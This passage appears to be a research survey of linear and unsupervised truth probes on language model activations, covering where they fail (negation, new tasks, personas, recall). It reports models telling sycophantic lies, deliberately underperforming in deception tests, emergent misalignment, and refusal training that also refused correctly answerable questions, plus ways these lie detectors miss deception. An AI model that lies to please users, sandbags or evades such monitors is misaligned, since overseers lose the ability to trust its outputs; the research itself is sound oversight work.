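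Simple directions do less well on mixed material. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini used the main direction along which activations differ within pairs, which is similar to the difference of means. This direction scored 0.938 on the 45 pairs of well-known facts, and logistic regression scored 0.989. On a mixture of obscure facts and popular misconceptions, the direction scored 0.638 and logistic regression scored 0.841.

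### Fitting a probe without labels

All these methods need someone to label which examples are true, which is a problem if the purpose is to check claims that people cannot check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

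The builder takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No". The most obvious difference between their activations is the final word. To remove it, the builder subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

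loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term discourages this because it is smaller when one version has a probability near zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

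To answer a question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives 0.85 in the first case. But swapping the two probabilities for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the method sorts the versions into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups on the test data and reported the higher accuracy. This uses a small amount of label information and prevents accuracy from falling below 50%. The loss also has no term for truth, so the probe could learn any other feature that takes opposite values in the two versions.

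### Setting the threshold

The midpoint between the averages, or a probability of 0.5, is a natural threshold when half the examples are true, though it may need adjusting for real outputs.

Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and kept only the answers to which a linear probe gave a probability above 0.5 of being correct. The probe had been trained on simple statements, with no quiz answers. This filter kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. A higher threshold would reject more wrong answers, but also more correct ones.

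### Why the early results were persuasive

Burns and colleagues published the first results for contrast-consistent search in December 2022. They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, but left one model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the model directly and adjusting its answers to be half "Yes" and half "No". Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Contrast-consistent search was more accurate than the model's own answers even though it used neither labels nor outputs, which suggested that the information was already in the activations. More than 60% of the gain came from a single model, T5. On GPT-J, the only one of the five that generates text the way current chatbots do, accuracy rose from 56.0%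 to 61.7%.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers seemed to have misled the model in its output but not internally. Burns and colleagues were cautious about this result because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's behaviour. The unfamiliar prompt, rather than the false answers in it, may have lowered the accuracy.

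On unseen topics, Azaria and Mitchell's probe for OPT-6.7B had an accuracy of 0.71. The same network trained on sentence encodings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, scored 0.54, as did OPT itself when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked whether a sentence was true. The probe seemed to find something that was missing from OPT's answers, but OPT was a weak model and poor at following such prompts. When Azaria and Mitchell asked GPT-4 about the 245 sentences that OPT had written, its answers matched the human labels 84% of the time, well above the accuracy of any of their probes.

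Marks and Tegmark made the strongest case, combining several kinds of evidence. In two-dimensional plots of activations from Llama 2 13B and 70B, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, even though the plotting method did not use the labels. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where Garg's text-only control scored at chance.

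One experiment tested whether the truth probes were only detecting probable text. It used probes trained on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one. These probes did well on translations, where true statements are also more probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability were opposed, as they often are in negated sentences. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

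Finally, they added the truth direction to the activations of false translations, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements exactly as it treats true ones, or the reverse. In Llama 2 13B, a difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. Directions from logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19, despite classifying about equally well. In the 70B model, the two methods had similar effects.

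In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from the nonfactual text also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in this experiment. Moving activations along a direction can evidently change whether a model labels a statement true, even if the direction came from data with no true statements. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than many readers thought that the model uses the direction the probe found, rather than the direction merely correlating with truth.

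### Which models have consistent truth directions

Negation is a hard test for a probe trained on affirmative sentences. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both mention the same city and country. A probe that had learned only which names go together would score false negated sentences higher than true ones.

Bao and colleagues ran this test on eight Llama models and six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, using the same facts in both forms. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, and that earlier failures on negation came from the models rather than the probes.

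This would change the interpretation of the early results, because Azaria and Mitchell reported their best accuracy on Llama 2 7B. But the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and the more capable models also differed in size and training data.

A separate control makes it unlikely that training the probes created the direction. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, probes on statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas every probe scored 1.0 with the real weights.

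Ying and colleagues report the broadest recent success. With help from Gemini 3 Pro, they wrote matched true and false statements covering definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. They adapted a fifth set, on ethical and unethical behaviour, from an existing dataset. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five sets scored above 0.95 on statements of that kind and transferred well to the other four. The transfer scores may be slightly optimistic because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method by how well probes transferred between these same sets. The probes failed almost entirely, scoring about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

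## Where activation probes stop working

The text a probe scores in use always differs in some way from its training data, whether by a single word, such as "not", or by an entirely new task. If the probe then fails, it may have learned something that merely accompanied truth in the training data, or the model's activations may no longer separate true from false. Training a new probe on the changed data helps to tell which. If the new probe works, the activations still separate true from false, and the old probe did not detect this.

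### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. They read activations at layers 52, 56 and 60. For each topic, they trained ten probes on the other topics and reported the most accurate one. On ordinary statements, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They then negated statements from two of the datasets, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the range of accuracy over the three layers:

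| Topic | Original statements | Negated, after training on affirmative statements about other topics | Negated, after adding the topic's own affirmative statements and negated ones from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.57–0.63 |

An accuracy of 0.37 means the probes tended to label true negations false and false ones true. The probes in the last column had also trained on the affirmative version of every fact in the test, but still did little better than chance. Those extra statements may have hurt as much as they helped, because a probe that recognises a true fact could easily label its negation true too.

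Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels, had an accuracy between 0.50, the lowest possible score, and 0.57 on pairs of statements and their negations. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It separated the sentences by whether they contained a negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted each group's average activation. Their probe was a small neural network, which can still tell two groups apart if their activations are spread differently around the same average.

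In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced the failure to the way true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. True statements lie on the same side along one direction whether or not they contain a negation, but negation swaps the sides along the other. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements equally well, so training a probe only on affirmative statements does not favor the first direction.

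An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the effect. The first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 for true affirmative statements and −2 for false ones, with the signs reversed for negated statements. The mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones is (2, 4) if the training data contains only affirmative statements, and (2, 0) if it contains both kinds in equal numbers.

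| Statement | Activation | Score after affirmative training | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe ranks negated statements backwards, and the second ranks all the statements correctly. *Truth is Universal* reports a subspace of activations that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. A classifier built on it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

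This picture depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation in Llama 3.1 8B that each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.09, roughly the four-to-one ratio of the invented example. Layer 7 is also among the layers where their city probe ranked negated sentences backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more and the other's share was falling. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

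Builders can avoid the problem by training the probe on negated statements too and, in newer models, by reading a middle layer. But layer choice alone doesn't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann read some of the last layers of LLaMA 30B. The model's age may also matter, since Bao and colleagues found that probes for weaker Llama models failed on negation while probes for stronger ones succeeded.

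### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements from four datasets by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on other statements with the same alteration, in order to test the activations rather than how well a trained probe transfers. In all, they trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models.

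They used perplexity to measure how far each altered dataset was from the model's training text. They could check this measure directly for OLMo, whose training data is public. Datasets with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that appeared less often in the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Both linear probes and Azaria and Mitchell's network scored lower as perplexity rose. P(True)'s scores, which rely on the model's output, fell even faster. The network's scores also fell on the other three datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The decline was about as steep on the MMLU questions the model answered correctly, so the model's ignorance of the subject is unlikely to be the main cause.

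Two of the alterations did not fit the trend. Translation lowered scores sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. Negation had no effect on either kind of activation probe. This supports the view that the activations still encoded whether negated statements were true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed to detect this.

The other alterations are harder to interpret. A typo in a name or date, or a translation error, can make a true statement false without changing its label. Haller and colleagues describe noise such as a punctuation mark inserted every five characters as a way to produce unfamiliar text rather than a realistic test.

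Comparisons between models are also difficult. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to each model's AUROC against its perplexity. With Azaria and Mitchell's statements and network, the slope was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53) and almost flat for Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). A model with lower perplexity on altered text may have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC. A flat slope is also uninformative if the probe never worked. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, whose probe scored only 0.59 on the original statements, out of their comparison of model sizes. The linear probes for Gemma 3 had a slope of 0.00 in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, possibly because these probes also learned nothing.

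### Instructions and intermediate steps

The truth direction can change with the prompt even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with prompts that first asked whether the statement was correct. They trained probes on each and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Similarity was low between bare statements and questions, but high between differently worded questions.

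Adding the question greatly lowered the scores of probes trained on bare sums, especially at the layers where correct and incorrect sums first became separable. Adding four random words before the statement had little effect, so the extra length did not cause the drop. A neutral instruction to read the sentence shifted the directions but did not affect transfer in the same way as the question.

The question also helped probes trained on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B transfer almost perfectly to simple statements about cities, which they had not done without it. In the Gemma 2 models, it mainly improved transfer from statements that required counting to simpler ones. The safest choice is to collect training activations with the same prompt the model will receive in use.

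Probes did poorly on statements that required counting, and no prompt fixed this. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements saying that exactly two cities on a list were in a given country. With two cities on the list, probes scored almost 1.0. With five, probes trained on five-city statements scored about 0.75, and a probe trained on two-city statements scored only about 0.6. Most of the drop occurred as soon as the list had three cities, because the model then has to keep a count instead of checking each fact separately.

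Probes had similar trouble with arithmetic. Those trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three, and those trained on two-operation sums scored only about 0.65 on three-operation ones. The difficulty with counting appeared in all four models. In these cases the activations at the end of the statement may not contain the answer in any form that a linear probe can use, for example because the model hasn't worked out how many cities are in Germany.

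### A new task

The tests so far used prewritten text. When a probe is tested on a model's own answers, a change of task can also change what causes the errors. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The tasks included quiz questions, maths, film-review sentiment and common-sense reasoning. They subtracted any score below 0.5 from 1, so that 0.3 became 0.7, in case the probe's direction was merely reversed. This makes transfer look better than it would be for someone who didn't know about the reversal.

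For Mistral 7B Instruct, most scores were above 0.5. But when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of a detector that used only the lowest logit in the exact answer, little of the apparent transfer remained. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall or two kinds of common-sense reasoning. They concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truth, though they could not explain some results, including why transfer between TriviaQA and maths was stronger in one direction than the other.

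Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason why probes fail to transfer between tasks. They trained linear probes on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to seven datasets. Probes transferred between three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and maths. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the probes for two of the general-knowledge datasets had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers got similar results with two other models.

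They also trained probes with a penalty that forces most weights to zero, and the scores did not drop. Most pairs of these sparse probes shared less than 15% of the activation's 3,584 positions. In the earlier version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues found even less overlap between their directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA, with cosines below 0.15 in two small models, though a third model showed partial alignment.

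Training on more varied data did not fix the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the seven datasets and tested it on the seventh, it scored well below a probe trained on the seventh. They also tried to build the seventh dataset's direction as a weighted sum of the other six, but this fell short too. A system of 16 small neural networks, with another network choosing between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

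A stricter threshold can make probes accept fewer wrong answers, but they also accept fewer correct ones. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, their probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. A calibration method designed for several tasks lowered these figures to 9% and 23%, but the share of correct answers accepted also fell, from 52% to 24%.

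The evidence that probes fail to transfer is stronger than the evidence that their directions are orthogonal (perpendicular). In a space with 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. Limited training data also makes the estimated directions noisier, which pushes their cosine towards zero even if the model has a single underlying direction.

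### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones also scores sentences that fit neither class. Levinstein and Herrmann cite "France is hexagonal" and a claim that Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time. A linear probe measures position along only one direction, so a probability of 0.5 could mean that the activation lies between the true and false groups, or that it is far from both in some other direction.

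Researchers usually exclude such sentences from the training data because they can't label them reliably. A high test score is then no evidence of how the probe will classify them. But some are included anyway. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data include a statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider not clearly true.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), cited by Poulis and colleagues, proposes sorting statements into more than two classes and using activations from several tokens instead of one. Whoever adds a class must decide what belongs in it, and fiction is hard to classify. Ying and colleagues label the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor as true, because it is true within the story. Their probes for facts about the world transferred well to such statements, so they would be poor at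 separating fiction from fact.

### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues argue that the successes and failures are compatible. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, some directions in a model separate true from false in many domains, some in a few, and others in only one. A probe trained on one domain may pick up a mixture of these, so its failure in other domains doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

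Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth and worked to some extent on existing tests of deception, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probes failed on two new datasets, with scores of about 0.55.

The first contained sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with the biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, which it did only 8.5% of the time, they labelled the new answer a lie. For comparison, they used the same question and biography with a user who preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

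The second dataset reversed what the user expected. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave a true or false statement from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 and a perfect detector of violated expectations would score 1. The probes scored near 0.55, so they detected neither reliably. Probes trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so they had partly learned to rank true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones.

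Training on all the domains together raised scores on each one to about the level of its best single-domain probe. This was true even of the reversed dataset, so the joint probe must use information about the prompt as well as literal truth. It detects something closer to honesty as Ying and colleagues defined it.

Researchers looked for directions of different generality by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and training another probe on what was left. The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logic and 1.00 on insider trading. After several general directions had been removed, new probes could still separate true from false within a single domain but were close to chance on the others. This is direct evidence that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

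They also offer a reason to distrust low cosine similarity. Probes for definitions and facts had a cosine near zero, yet one transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.99. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, but the ordinary cosine treats every direction equally. Ying and colleagues instead weight it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

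similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √[(w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂)]

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. But if the two numbers in the activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes would give similar scores to most examples.

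The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on those data, another that gives similar scores will also do well. The weighted similarity can't predict transfer to a domain with no labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from that domain.

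Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes from the other domains scored 0.74 on sycophancy in versions of Llama 70B and 8B without this training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a corresponding drop only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily, so this result depends partly on how they fitted the probes.

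General directions were also less useful for changing the model's answers. Adding domain-specific directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B improved the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while adding general directions worsened them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output.

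### Joint training and unseen domains

If a general direction can be a combination of domain-specific ones, a probe can succeed on several domains without a shared representation of truth. Suppose that true and false statements separate along (1, 0, 0) in one domain, (0, 1, 0) in another and (0, 0, 1) in a third. A probe trained on the first two could learn (1, 1, 0) and classify both perfectly. It would give every statement in the third domain a score of 0, so its AUROC there would be 0.5.

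Two results from Azizian and colleagues fit this example. A probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as one made by adding up seven separate probes. When they left a dataset out of training, scores on that dataset dropped substantially.

Some evidence suggests that joint training helps beyond the domains it covers. Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe on the five kinds of truth and the two new lying datasets, and it did about as well as the best single-domain probe on the deception tests. Those tests were fairly easy, since some single-domain probes already transferred to them. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer across tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets, which may have been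 too few.

The spectrum hypothesis also leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. Ying et al. used prewritten statements and deliberate deception, whereas Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. tested probes on mistakes that models made while trying to answer correctly. A direction that separates honest from dishonest output may not detect a wrong answer that the model treats as right.

Holding out one whole domain at a time therefore tests a joint probe better than randomly splitting all the data. If Ying and colleagues had not collected sycophantic lies, they could not have predicted the failure from their probes' high scores on the five kinds of truth. They recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that probes may still miss new kinds of deception.

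## What activation probes read instead of truth

Researchers have proposed several things that activation probes may detect instead of truth, and a single probe may depend on more than one of them.

### Recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, regardless of whether the result is true. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in its training text. This error comes from the same process as a correct answer. The model might also say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland despite having learned nothing about her, which is an error produced by a different process.

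To test this, they had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The facts came from Wikidata, a public database. The model got 3,506 right. They then sorted the errors by how strongly each one depended on the person's name:

1. They recorded the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. They blocked attention to the name and recorded the probabilities again.
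3. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
4. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. Otherwise, they called it unassociated.

This gave 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then measured how well various signals separated each kind from correct answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The first three signals in the table are trained probes:

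| Signal | AUROC, unassociated | AUROC, associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The arrangement of the activations fits these scores. At layer 25, the final-token activations for unassociated hallucinations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another, presumably because they contained little besides the shared template. For correct answers and associated hallucinations, the average was about 0.2, because each activation contained information about a different person. Unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster, while associated ones overlapped almost completely with correct answers.

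If this explanation is right, probes will tend to miss the most plausible errors. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of errors about the least popular people but 29% of errors about the most popular, whom users probably ask about more often. A single overall score would hide this weakness, because with this study's mix of errors, a detector that scored 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones would score 0.89 overall.

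The same overlap limited attempts to train the model to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such hallucinations, but only 28% of those that led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them to only 33%.

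The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the probes detect recall itself. Page views alone scored 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations, so much of the probes' success there could come from recognising obscure people. The sorting method also explains some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers, because it classes errors as associated when they depend heavily on the name. As independent support, Cheang and colleagues offer a test in which they corrupted the activations at the name. But the name can affect the final token only through attention, so this test is not fully independent of the sorting.

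The score of 0.69 is still above chance. The activations may contain some information about truth beyond recall, or the probe may have distinguished the four kinds of question, which would raise its score if the model's error rates differed between them. The study covered only short factual completions by two fairly small models.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer, right or wrong. The models learned to predict the strength of this preference before they learned to predict accuracy, and only the first ability transferred between datasets. On an unfamiliar topic, a model that confidently recalls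 a wrong association would therefore predict that its answer is correct.

### The most prominent difference

In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested whether contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, finds truth or just the most prominent feature. They added the word "banana" to half of their pairs of answered questions and "shed" to the other half, and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the probes separated "banana" from "shed" instead of true from false.

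This is surprising at first, because the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question contain the same added word, while the method looks for a feature that differs between them. But a probe can combine the added word with the answer:

| Added word | p(yes) | p(no) | Loss | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities p(yes) and p(no) add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. Yet the final answer, which averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), depends only on the added word. Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations doesn't prevent this, because it removes the effect of the answer alone but not the effect of the answer combined with the word.

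Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe with zero loss exists for every way of dividing the questions into two groups. The proof does not guarantee that the probe is linear, but the experiment showed that linear probes can learn at least some of these divisions, so low loss is no evidence that a probe detects truth.

More natural features had similar effects. When the prompt described another person's view, the probes learned to predict that view, especially if the prompt made it prominent. Asking the model to imagine it was a very literal professor made the probes much more accurate on TruthfulQA, as did a similar instruction that didn't mention a professor. K-means, a standard clustering method with no rule about negation, did about as well as contrast-consistent search when applied to the differences between paired activations.

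Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined the method on GPT-J and UnifiedQA, using datasets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. One result was in its favour: a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each. But the loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe gets by giving every statement a probability of 0.4:

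(0.4 − 0.6)² + 0.4² = 0.2

The probes often rated both versions of a question as true, or both as false, so their accuracy must have come from something other than the consistency they were trained for. Even probes with random weights were fairly accurate, although the trained ones did better.

Roger also repeated the search 20 times, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. Burns and colleagues had hypothesised that a model would have only a few truth-like features, few enough to check each one and find the model's beliefs. Having 20 usable directions makes this checking harder, though they need not represent 20 different features. For example, if 20 numbers in an activation are all 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, each number works as a detector by itself, even though they all contain the same information.

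These criticisms apply less to probes trained with labels. Such training does not favour detecting "banana" unless the word's frequency differs between true and false examples. But Farquhar and colleagues also raised a deeper problem that labels do not solve: a model may represent other people's beliefs in much the same way as its own. They tried to show that contrast-consistent search could find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They still thought the hypothesis was probably correct, and suspected that the model was too weak or that their code had a bug.

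### The preceding text

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether a probe's score for a statement depends on the sentences before it. Some examples described a picture the model could not see, with a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". Others used school science, where the model might already know the answer. They trained four kinds of probe on two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo 7B, then changed or removed the premise.

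The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones, including unrelated sentences and even strings of random characters, often changed their scores too. Schouten and colleagues measured these errors relative to the effect of the original premise. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the original premise and 0.6 after an unrelated one. The original premise moved the score by 0.3 and the unrelated one by 0.1, so the error is one third.

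It is reasonable for a probe to be sensitive to a relevant premise, since judging whether the children are wet requires some information about the picture. But this sensitivity means that the probe estimates whether a statement is true given the preceding text, which may differ from whether it is true. In the Sydney example, such a probe could rate the chatbot's answer as true because it matches the brochure.

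It is less clear what a probe should do when the prompt calls a premise incorrect. The premise's effect on the hypothesis should reverse or disappear if the model accepts this label, but stay the same if the model relies on its own assessment of the premise. No probe that responds to premises can meet both standards. The probes' errors varied with the layer, the model and the type of data, so no simple correction would work for all of them.

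Schouten and colleagues left out sentences about specific people to reduce the chance that the probes would pick up those people's beliefs. They acknowledge that they still could not separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones.

### The speaker's viewpoint

A probe's score may also depend on the persona the model is asked to adopt. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The probes' scores for these falsehoods also shifted towards true.

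Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a much smaller shift. They studied ten historical figures and five generic characters, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each one, they compared false statements that the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected, so that only the speaker's opinion varied. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

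The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05. When they had the model assert one of these falsehoods and then replied that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claim 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by its claims 62% of the time.

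The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. This fine-tuning raised scores by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible. A probe can therefore distinguish some role-play from a deeper change in what the model treats as true. A lie detector that assumes the model's beliefs never change would be unreliable after such a deeper change.

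The results do not directly contradict Ghosh's, because the models, statements and measures differ. Sturgeon and colleagues also found some effect of viewpoint. With a persona prompt, falsehoods the character believed scored higher relative to those the character rejected, for all 15 characters. They doubt that the truth probe simply detects what the character would say, because a probe trained to separate the two kinds of falsehood was nearly perpendicular to it. That is weak evidence, since Ying and colleagues found that a probe could transfer almost perfectly to another domain even when the two domains' probes were nearly perpendicular.

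### Decodable and used

Ghosh also tested whether the models' answers depended on the directions the probes had found. Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. The scores of another probe, placed where the model was about to answer, correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh tested linear probes only, and is fairly confident that their scores follow the persona but less sure of the mechanism.

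Information is decodable if a classifier can extract it from the activations, and used if the model's later computation depends on it. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, but later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first number can predict the output perfectly, even though changing only that number would not affect the output.

If removing a direction has little effect, that also doesn't prove that the model ignores truth, because the same information may remain elsewhere. When Roger removed the first direction that contrast-consistent search had found in UnifiedQA, a new probe was still 91% accurate, down from 92%. Removing instead the difference between the average true and false activations reduced accuracy to about 50%.

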